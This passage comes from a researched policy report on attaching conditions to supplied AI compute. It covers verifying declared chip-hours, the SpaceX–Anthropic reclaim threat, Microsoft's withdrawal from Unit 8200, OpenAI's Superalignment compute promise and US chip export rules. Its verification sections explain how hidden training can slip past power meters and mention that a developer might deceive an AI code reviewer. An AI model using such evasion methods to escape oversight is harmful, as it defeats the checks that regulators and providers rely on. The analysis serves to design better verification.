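360,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations.

The monthly gap is more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 (3.14 × 10^23 operations, by Shavit's figures) and slightly less than Chinchilla needed. It is small by current standards. A training run at the old reporting threshold of 10^26 operations is about 190 times larger, so the recipient would need 16 years of such gaps to complete one.

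Unexplained compute is more useful than this comparison suggests because training methods are improving. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that developers need about a third as much compute each year as the year before to reach the same ability. If that held between 2022 and 2026, 5 × 10^23 operations now would achieve what 4 × 10^25 did when Chinchilla appeared. For a given percentage, the amount of unexplained compute also grows with the size of the data centre. An owner who accounts for 95 per cent of a million chips leaves 50,000 unexplained, enough to perform 10^26 operations in two months. A rule for large owners should therefore limit the number of unexplained operations rather than the percentage.

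#### Hidden work inside declared hours

Accounting in chip-hours also misses computation done by chips running faster than declared. The recipient says that its chips reach 40 per cent of their top speed. If they reach 45 per cent, the extra speed during the 6.84 million verified hours supplies 1.2 × 10^24 operations, more than twice as many as the missing hours. Counting operations directly does not entirely solve this, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra operations could be repeated calculations, or they could have trained a second model.

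A power meter might seem to settle the matter, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work could escape it. The energy per operation varies with the voltage, the number format and even the values the chip is multiplying. A cheat can run the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the savings on hidden work. If the owner cannot also save on cooling and other overheads, and the machine has enough free time, the hidden work as a share of the machine's capacity can reach

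*h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) / *r*_hidden.

Here *h* is the share of capacity taken up by declared work, *r*_high and *r*_low are the most and least energy that each declared operation might use, and *r*_hidden is the least that a hidden operation might use. Suppose the declared work takes up half the machine and needs between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy per operation, while hidden operations need 0.5. The hidden work can then take up 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8) / 0.5, or 40 per cent of capacity, without drawing more power than an honest owner might.

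On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format. Real schedules may not reach this worst case, but they did find one that hid at least 41 per cent. The worst case fell to 5.9 per cent when they assumed that inspectors could repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions and that the owner faced other restrictions.

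If the same limit applied to the 10,000 H100s, the recipient could still hide about 1.5 × 10^24 operations a month. This is three times the earlier gap, mainly because hidden work is assumed here to run at full speed. It is therefore optimistic to assume that an inspector relying on a power meter could account for 95 per cent of the compute.

Scher and Thiergart note that limits on the links between chips avoid this problem, because nobody then needs to know how efficiently the chips were working.

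### What the work was for

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on research that makes AI more capable. A provider that allows only safety research has almost the same task, because it also has to separate permitted experiments from forbidden ones.

The experiments can be very small. Scher cites a study of the improvements behind two leading language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. About half of the improvements needed no more than eight H100s to develop, or around 10^21 operations in total. The recipient's 10,000 chips can perform that many in just over four minutes. The 360,000 unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large modern training run but enough for about 500 such projects.

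Chip signals rarely help identify forbidden research. They could enforce a ban on all new training, but Scher thinks most realistic definitions of forbidden research are too subtle for that, so someone has to look at the ideas. Of the 28 measures Scher lists, the most promising for a declared organisation involve using AI to read its code and monitor what its own AI systems are working on. The reviewing AI could flag a program that appears to break the rules without showing the code to a person. But the inspectors would have to be sure that it saw all the code, and a clever developer might deceive it.

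Registering experiments in advance would mostly prevent accidental violations. It would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse, since a researcher who ran an unregistered experiment could not claim to have misunderstood the rules. However, even an honest reviewer may struggle to predict where a line of research will lead.

Scher also suggests inspecting large training runs for methods nobody has seen before. A group might develop a forbidden improvement on a few chips of its own, where no inspector would find it. But the group would probably need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and the review would catch the new method there. This suits a provider well, because it controls the large cluster and doesn't have to find the small one.

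Whistleblowers may become less useful as AI does more of the research. A secret project that needs fifty engineers has fifty people who might report it. If AI systems can do the engineers' work, the project still needs compute, but very few people will be in a position to report it.

#### Writing a "safety research only" condition

Suppose a provider lends the 7.2 million chip-hours for safety research only. Two fair-minded reviewers could read every line of code and still disagree about whether the recipient complied. A researcher who trains a model to deceive people, in order to test a method for detecting deception, runs much the same program as someone who wants a deceptive model. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make the model safer, but it also makes it easier to sell. Chips, meters and audits can't resolve such a disagreement, because it is about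 what counts as safety research.

The provider can replace the vague condition with narrower ones that it can check:

| Condition | How to check it | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10^24 operations | Bills and workload classification | Hundreds of small experiments on any subject |
| Only the models named in the proposal | A reviewer compares the model files and code | Using those models for commercial research |
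| Only registered experiments | A reviewer reads the code and the experiment logs | Experiments that turn out to help capability more than safety |
| All results published | Anyone can look | Results that the recipient never writes up |

The first condition barely reduces the recipient's privacy, and a cloud company could enforce it now. The third comes closest to what the provider wants, but a reviewer has to read the proposals and decide which experiments count as safety research before the work begins. After that, the reviewer only has to check code and records to establish whether the recipient ran the experiments it registered.

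## Whether companies withdraw compute they supply

A provider that discovers a breach still has to decide whether to cut the customer off. Aid donors that discovered breaches usually kept paying, and few cloud companies have publicly faced this choice.

### SpaceX's threat to Anthropic

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, whose chatbot, Grok, competes with Claude. Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. In February Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" and accused it of hating men, heterosexuals, white people and Asians, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. He now said he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. He added that SpaceX reserved "the right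 to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and saw a new supply risk for Anthropic. Musk's statement contains all four parts of a condition, but very loosely. The rule is to avoid harming humanity, the check was a series of conversations, the penalty is losing a data centre, and the decision-maker seems to be the head of a competing company. The February post suggests that such a rule could be applied very broadly, since someone who considers a biased chatbot misanthropic might also consider it harmful to humanity.

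Musk made the threat on X, his social network. The press release did not include it, and it was unclear whether the contract did, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*.

#### What the filings say

SpaceX and Anthropic both sold shares to the public in 2026, so both had to describe their agreements to the SEC, the US securities regulator. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' descriptions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) also gives the earliest terms.

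| Date in 2026 | Who described the terms | Monthly payment | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX, in its first public filing | $1.25 billion | On 90 days' notice |
| 28 May | Musk, on X | Not stated | After 180 days, with 90 days' notice |
| 12 June | SpaceX, in its final prospectus | $1.25 billion | On 90 days' notice, after an initial three months |
| 26 October | Anthropic, in its prospectus | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

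Three months plus 90 days is roughly 180 days, so Musk may have been describing the June terms inexactly. He also said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term, and that SpaceX might need the machines back "if compute gets super tight", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. This gives SpaceX a second, purely commercial reason to withdraw. If it gave notice, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was trying to protect humanity or wanted the compute for Grok.

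The published exit terms contain no clause about harm, but nobody outside the two companies can rule one out, because SpaceX did not file the contracts themselves. The SEC's staff asked about this on 29 May, and SpaceX replied that these were ordinary business contracts on which it did not substantially depend. It said it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models, and that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences".

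If that is right, SpaceX doesn't need a harm clause after the initial periods, because it can give notice for any reason or none. A harm clause would matter only if SpaceX wanted to leave earlier or faster. Musk's statement therefore describes a power SpaceX will mostly have anyway, and adds a promise about when it might use it. Anthropic has no published way to enforce that promise.

The later amendments made it harder for SpaceX to carry out its threat to take its chips back. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice from about August 2026. By October, within six months of the threat, the two companies had moved the earliest notice date to January 2027 and more than doubled the monthly payment, and SpaceX had agreed to supply many more chips.

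#### The position in November 2026

Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November kept the October terms. It puts total spending at up to $120.5 billion under agreements that run into 2029, assuming neither side leaves early. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, the first agreement would end around April 2027 and the second in late May or June.

On 11 November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts circulated on X. According to the summary, Anthropic would not extend its compute deal with SpaceX beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Infobae was not aware of a cancellation notice from either side. A week later, Musk said Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts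 of compute, as IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports. Anthropic had announced no such order.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the prospectus also cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of the risks of AI acting on its own. Those incidents may fall far short of what Musk had in mind, but he has never said what would be enough. In November he was talking about selling Anthropic more compute.

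Anthropic's other large suppliers have less freedom to leave. Infobae reports that most of its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft can be cancelled only if one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. Based on figures thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has to pay these three companies about $252 billion in total whether or not it uses the machines. A supplier with a contract like this could enforce a safety condition only if the contract stated the condition in advance and made breaking it a serious breach. SpaceX does not appear to have written its condition down in advance.

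### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, which gave it a specific reason to withdraw services from a customer in 2025. On 6 August the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened a review with help from an outside law firm. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

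Smith said the reviewers had read Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages between staff, but not the customer's data, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The records showed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands as well as Microsoft's AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. But Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

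An earlier review had the same limit. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. It acted only after people with inside knowledge talked to journalists. Their accounts belong to the whistleblower layer of the six-layer verification scheme described earlier, and Microsoft's usage records corroborated them.

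The withdrawal came too late to deprive the unit of the recordings, which are as easy to move as a finished model. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft's announcement. According to the newspaper's intelligence sources, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

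Microsoft also limited its own losses by disabling only particular services for one unit and continuing its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. A company is more likely to carry out a small threat like this than one that would end the whole relationship, but a partial withdrawal leaves the customer with more ways to continue.

### A contract that limits suspension

Some customers use the contract to protect themselves from withdrawal. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. The Guardian and its partners reported in October 2025 that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting the government's access, even if the government breaks their standard terms of service. A company that suspended or restricted access would face financial penalties and a lawsuit. Israeli officials reportedly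 wanted these terms because they feared that employees, shareholders or activists would press the companies to withdraw.

The full contract is not public, and Google's account is different. It has said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Both accounts could be accurate, because the ministries could have agreed to follow Google's rules while Google agreed not to cut them off for breaking them.

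The Guardian also reported that Microsoft had bid for Nimbus and that its refusal of some of the terms had hurt its bid. If so, a customer that expected to be controversial chose suppliers willing to give up the right to withdraw service, which Microsoft later used. A cloud company that insists on keeping this right may lose a large order to its competitors. This is a reason to doubt that commercial providers will impose strict terms voluntarily, and an argument for making some terms compulsory for all of them.

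If Unit 8200 moved its data to Amazon under the Nimbus terms, Amazon would have had much less power than the previous supplier to withdraw service. The reports do not establish which contract would have covered the move.

### A provider that doesn't deliver

Recipients may also never receive the compute they were promised. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team, over the next four years, 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then.

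OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its allocation never came close to 20 per cent, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Jeremy Kahn of Fortune in May 2024. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that month that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team at about the same time, less than a year into the four years.

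Even a determined auditor would have had trouble checking the promise, because it set no schedule. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. It could have given the team 20 units at once, 5 units a year for four years, or nothing until the fourth year. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by then. If its total later grew to 400 units, 5 units a year would be little more than 1 per cent of that total. An outsider who heard "20 per cent" would probably have expected much more.

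OpenAI both provided the compute and judged whether it had kept its promise. Because the team was part of the company, it couldn't easily sue or switch to another provider, but its leaders could resign, and two of them did.

Google got much better protection when it rented about 110,000 chips from SpaceX in June 2026. SpaceX had to deliver them by 30 September. If it was more than a month late, Google could cancel or take fewer chips at a lower price, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. The contract states a quantity, a date and a remedy, so enforcing it doesn't require judging anyone's motives. A donor who promises compute for safety research could offer the same terms, for instance by placing chip-hours in an account the donor cannot draw on.

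### When a threat to withdraw is credible

#### Other customers and revenue

SpaceX's threat was probably weakest when Musk made it. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* cites a report that the company was using only 11 per cent of its chips' potential before the deal. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, told Roytburg that Musk would not want billions of dollars' worth of chips sitting idle. By December Musk was looking for outside chips to rent, so SpaceX could have used any machines it took back.

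SpaceX has found other customers. Google agreed to pay it $920 million a month from October 2026. The startup Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month from July, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026). But Anthropic's payments at full delivery are more than three times Google's and about twenty times Reflection's. SpaceX could probably rent out the chips again at some price, but it would need several large customers to replace Anthropic, and it would lose $3.1 billion for every month that all the chips were idle.

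An unnamed customer supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. SpaceX told the SEC in June that it did not substantially depend on Anthropic, but the third-quarter figure makes that harder to believe.

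#### The recipient's alternatives

To be effective, withdrawal must also hurt the recipient. Anthropic has software that moves work between different kinds of chips at several cloud companies, and it is leasing its own data centres to reduce its dependence on competitors (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Frontier developers rarely rely on one data centre. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud division, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for the next three, six and twelve months.

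For now, though, Anthropic needs compute it can get quickly. According to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the company's amended filing, in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), Anthropic received $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its $9.9 billion spending on compute and infrastructure. Anthropic does not name the supplier, and short-term compute costs more per unit, so it provides a smaller share of Anthropic's actual computing. Many of Anthropic's replacement contracts depend on other companies' financing or permits, and it expects to make nearly all the payments on those contracts after September 2027. SpaceX could withdraw several months earlier. A threat by SpaceX to withdraw would therefore be strongest in mid-2027, and weaker each year after that if Anthropic's own data centres open on schedule.

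#### Notice periods

A notice period makes withdrawal cheaper for the provider, because the current customer keeps paying while the provider looks for a new one. At Anthropic's full rate, payments over a 90-day notice period come to about $9.3 billion. The notice period also gives an honest recipient time to move its work.

As a safety measure, the same period is a serious weakness. The June agreement covered about 325,000 chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, they could perform

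325,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^27 operations

during 90 days, or ten times the old US reporting threshold. A developer that had done something dangerous enough to lose its compute could complete a very large training run before the machines went dark. This problem has a fairly simple solution, which is to use two different clauses. Either side could leave for commercial reasons on 90 days' notice, while a short list of specified breaches would let the provider suspend service immediately.

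#### The test and the judge

The list of breaches has to be short and factual. "Harming humanity" is too vague to enforce consistently, and even a more concrete test can cover too much. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who violated its usage policy. If every violation counted as a breach by Anthropic, a supplier would always have an excuse to withdraw. A better test would be whether the developer started a training run above a stated size without notifying the regulator, or refused an agreed audit. Microsoft's rule on mass surveillance names a specific activity, but somebody still has to decide what counts as mass surveillance.

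The person who applies the test should not gain from the result. Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management gave the SpaceX deal an 80 per cent chance of lasting two years, and told Roytburg that he was worried more by Musk's habit of changing his mind than by the provision itself. Giving the decision to an arbitrator both companies had accepted in advance would remove most of that uncertainty. It would also help the provider, because customers and investors would have less reason to suspect it of using safety as an excuse to hurt a rival.

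The arbitrator needs time, so the contract has to settle what happens to the compute during a dispute. A guilty recipient will drag out the case if the machines keep running, but if they stop, a provider that competes with the recipient can do serious damage with a false accusation. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 1.7 times its spending on compute and infrastructure. At that ratio, a month without $3.1 billion of compute could put more than $5 billion of sales at risk. A provider that had to pay compensation on that scale for a wrongful suspension would accuse carefully, but it might also hesitate when the accusation was true. Stopping only new training runs during the dispute, while existing services continued, would reduce the harm from either suspending an innocent recipient or continuing to supply a guilty one. The arbitrator would then need a reliable way to tell training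 from inference.

A company can include most of these features in its commercial contracts, but it must be willing to risk losing the sale to a less demanding competitor. A government can require them of every provider it regulates, or order a provider to cut off a customer's compute.

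## What US chip export licences show

The United States already attaches conditions to the supply of compute on a very large scale. A company that wants to send advanced AI chips to China, or to any of about 45 other countries, first needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. BIS can set terms on who uses the chips and for what. But BIS doesn't own the chips and can't switch them off, and it deals mainly with sellers, who lose control of the chips at delivery.

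### How a licence follows a chip

US export rules apply to a chip wherever it goes and whoever owns it. A foreign data centre breaks them if it knowingly buys chips that somebody else exported without a licence, according to a guide for data-centre operators from Mondaq (2026). An owner may also need permission to send the chips to another country or transfer them within the same one. For most violations, the government doesn't have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the law.

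The civil fine is about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. BIS can also ban a company from dealing in US exports or put it on the Entity List. For a foreign data centre with no property in the United States, losing access to future chips is probably a bigger threat than a fine, which it might never pay.

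### The Gulf deals

In May 2025 the United States agreed to allow large exports of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. US officials had worried for years about the security of chips in the region, so the deals covered a select group of users and came with strict security and reporting requirements.

Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) describes two facilities built to meet such terms. KAUST, a Saudi university, used the conditions in its export licence as the basis for the controls on the GPU section of its Shaheen III supercomputer. G42, an Emirati AI company, works inside what the paper calls a "Regulated Technology Environment", which the US government has validated. Alvarez & Marsal, a consulting firm, discloses a commercial interest in both. It is the Commerce Department's approved security consultant for the KAUST machine, and its team helped design G42's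 controls while at another firm. The paper also recommends giving outside consultants a permanent role in such deals.

As evidence of success, the paper cites Shaheen III's rank of 22nd among the world's supercomputers and G42's strong Arabic and medical models. These results show that a facility can do good work under strict terms, but not that the terms prevented any misuse. The paper also acknowledges that both projects had unusual advantages, including backing from heads of state, years of preparation and individually negotiated licence conditions.

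The United States has since made supply to the Emirates more routine. BIS now presumes that it will approve most licence applications for chips going there, and a shipment needs no licence if the recipient and every user are on a list of approved organisations, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). This saves a lot of paperwork, but BIS gives up the chance to review each shipment to a listed organisation.

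### Selling H200s to China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with a case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. To qualify, the seller has to make nine certifications, which fall into four groups.

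Some licence conditions protect American buyers. The seller must certify that the exports won't delay any US order or divert factory capacity from US customers. The total computing power of a product shipped to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers of the same product.

Another condition is that an independent laboratory in the United States has to confirm the technical specifications of the hardware in each shipment. The laboratory may test a sample, but it has to choose the sample itself. It can't have a financial stake in anyone involved in the sale.

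The third group concerns users. The seller confirms that the chips are not for military or weapons work, describes how the buyer screens its own customers, and lists any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Finally, if the buyer rents out the chips, the seller must verify that models trained on them will not go to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. This condition is meant to extend control from the chips to the finished model, but the rule contains no method for detecting copies of a model.

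BIS says it will routinely confirm "relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate. Its standard estimate for completing a licence application is 29.7 minutes, which seems too low for a seller that has to account for global factory capacity.

The government also charges a 25 per cent tariff on these chips when they enter the United States on their way to China, according to Mondaq's (2026) summary of the January rule. It therefore has some of the same incentive to approve sales that a cloud company has. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, $2.4 billion of sales would bring in $600 million.

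#### What Nvidia sold

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October 2026. That figure covers the whole Hopper generation, including the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance.

The Chinese government then became the main obstacle, restricting imports of the H200 because it wants companies to use Chinese chips. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if Nvidia kept to the 50 per cent limit, it must have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s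 to American customers.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. There is therefore little evidence of whether the January conditions restrain a Chinese buyer over several years.

### Renting to Chinese companies abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in another country. Since October 2023, US rules had restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but they did not specify whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve China.

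ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that by November 2026, chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of the compute it could use to train its most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative, and its April estimate of the rented share of all Chinese compute was higher, at more than a third.

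BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in China or about two dozen other restricted places. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of those companies. It doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia.

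#### What 12 million units means

TPP is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it calculates with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip, and

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

ChinaTalk gives the same number, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch figure of about 750. Reaching the threshold takes fewer chips if they are more powerful. AMD's MI325X, for example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so about 570 are enough.

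TPP weights each operation by the bit length of the numbers involved, so it depends much less on the number format than a count of operations does. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but each counts for half as much, so its TPP stays about the same.

At the speed assumed throughout, 760 H100s could perform

760 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 10^25 operations

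in a year. A customer just below the threshold would need about ten years to reach the old US reporting line of 10^26.

TPP measures how much capacity a customer has, not how much it uses, so a data centre can calculate it from a list of the chips assigned to each customer, without looking at their work. The rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centres that operate as one pool, but apparently not across unconnected ones. Ten unconnected sites could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company. This would work poorly for training one very large model but well for running many copies of a finished one.

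#### Customer checks

Suppliers have to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. This is sensible because a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding questions.

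The supplier also has to look beyond the immediate customer. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a Singaporean company's use of rented chips counts as Chinese use if the company trains a model for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

The condition still applies after delivery. If a data centre later starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its permission. This applies even if the current owner had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers that ship without a licence must inform recipients of this duty in writing. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the condition.

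#### Five more countries and a 90-day deadline

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that someone there will divert them. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt, but their suppliers have to report the shipments monthly. BIS also warns that a country that tolerates evasion could face restrictions on its exports to the United States or tighter controls on the chips it receives.

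Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". Like a long notice period in a rental contract, the delay weakens the control because customers can keep training until it ends. If Chinese companies used all 1.2 million H100-equivalents they rent for training until the deadline, they could perform almost 4 × 10^27 operations.

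Large companies acted long before the deadline. Within about a week of the rule taking effect, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, and data centres across Asia were trying to rent spare capacity to American customers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026). Earlier that month, Oracle had cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. BIS has also withheld supply. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-east Asia, and BIS returned every application without acting on it.

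Aid donors were rarely this firm. One difference is that the US government has a strategic reason to refuse compute to Chinese companies, whereas donors wanted recipients to have the money.

### Which conditions officials can check

The January and November rules combine facts that officials could confirm from records with promises that they would struggle to test.

| Condition | Who supplies the evidence | Can officials check it? |
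|---|---|---|
| The chip is within the speed limit | An independent US laboratory | Yes, before shipment |
| China gets at most half as much as US customers | The seller | Yes, from sales records |
| Exports don't delay US orders | The seller | Partly, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise |
| Chinese customers get no more than 12 million TPP without a licence | The data centre | Quantity: yes, with its records. Ownership: with more difficulty |
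| The chips stay in the approved country | The owner | Yes, through visits or location checks, if the owner cooperates |
| The seller has listed all restricted remote users | The buyer | They can check the names on the list but may not find missing ones |
| Nobody uses the chips for military work | The seller and buyer | Rarely, once the chips have arrived |
| Exempt chips run only recommender systems | The supplier | Only by examining the software |
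| No model goes to an undisclosed user | The buyer | Hardly at all |

The only independent check the January rule requires is the laboratory test, which covers something Nvidia's customers could measure themselves. The rule relies on certification for everything about how the chips are used. Certification still has some value because a false one is itself an offence, so prosecutors can charge a seller with lying even if they can't prove what the buyer did with the chips. But the seller may have unknowingly repeated a buyer's lie.

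The most vulnerable condition in the November rule is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users. A data centre needs no licence for compute that a Chinese company uses only for this purpose. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor serving Chinese customers, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance. Recommender systems also need training, so evidence of training on the chips wouldn't show whether the customer was complying. The scope of the exemption is also unclear, because the rule's introductory text, as Katten points out, would give existing recommender services only 90 days before they needed a licence.

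### How many chips get through

All estimates of chip smuggling are indirect. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into mainland China by the end of 2025, according to Alvarez & Marsal. The median estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's AI compute. The estimate shows that smuggling is substantial, but its range is too wide to reveal much about whether it is growing or shrinking.

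Other evidence is narrower but more concrete. In 2024 journalists documented eight smuggling networks, each with completed deals worth more than $100 million. Researchers also examine Chinese models for signs of the chips used to train them. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. The laboratories could have obtained those chips only by renting or smuggling them, and this method can't show which.

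#### The Shanghai racks

Bloomberg found the most specific evidence in loan documents. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a $14 million loan, and another company had used a Blackwell server to borrow $13.5 million. Both machines were in the same Shanghai data centre, according to Berlinski's *The Serial Number*. Reporters looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer.

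Gigabyte says it follows all applicable laws, and the reporters did not establish whether the US government had authorised the shipments. If it had not, the owners were confident enough to name a banned machine in a document filed with Chinese regulators. The document identified the rack because the lender needed to know exactly which one it could seize, and this let outsiders trace the rack in a way that nobody could trace the dollars from a misspent grant.

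#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents chips in South-east Asian data centres to Chinese customers. It has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting some to China. The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted the Shanghai machines.

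The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List in late November 2026, after $7.5 billion of deliveries. The listing blocks future purchases but doesn't retrieve the chips Megaspeed already has, so it serves mainly as a warning to other buyers.

The case also raised doubts about whether the government would enforce its rules against Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and returned 11 days later with President Trump's support. Trump reportedly assured Nvidia's board that Huang had not broken national security laws. ChinaTalk considers it uncertain whether the Commerce Department will enforce the new rule. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so the Commerce Department may not have been its strongest supporter.

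#### Prices, penalties and staff

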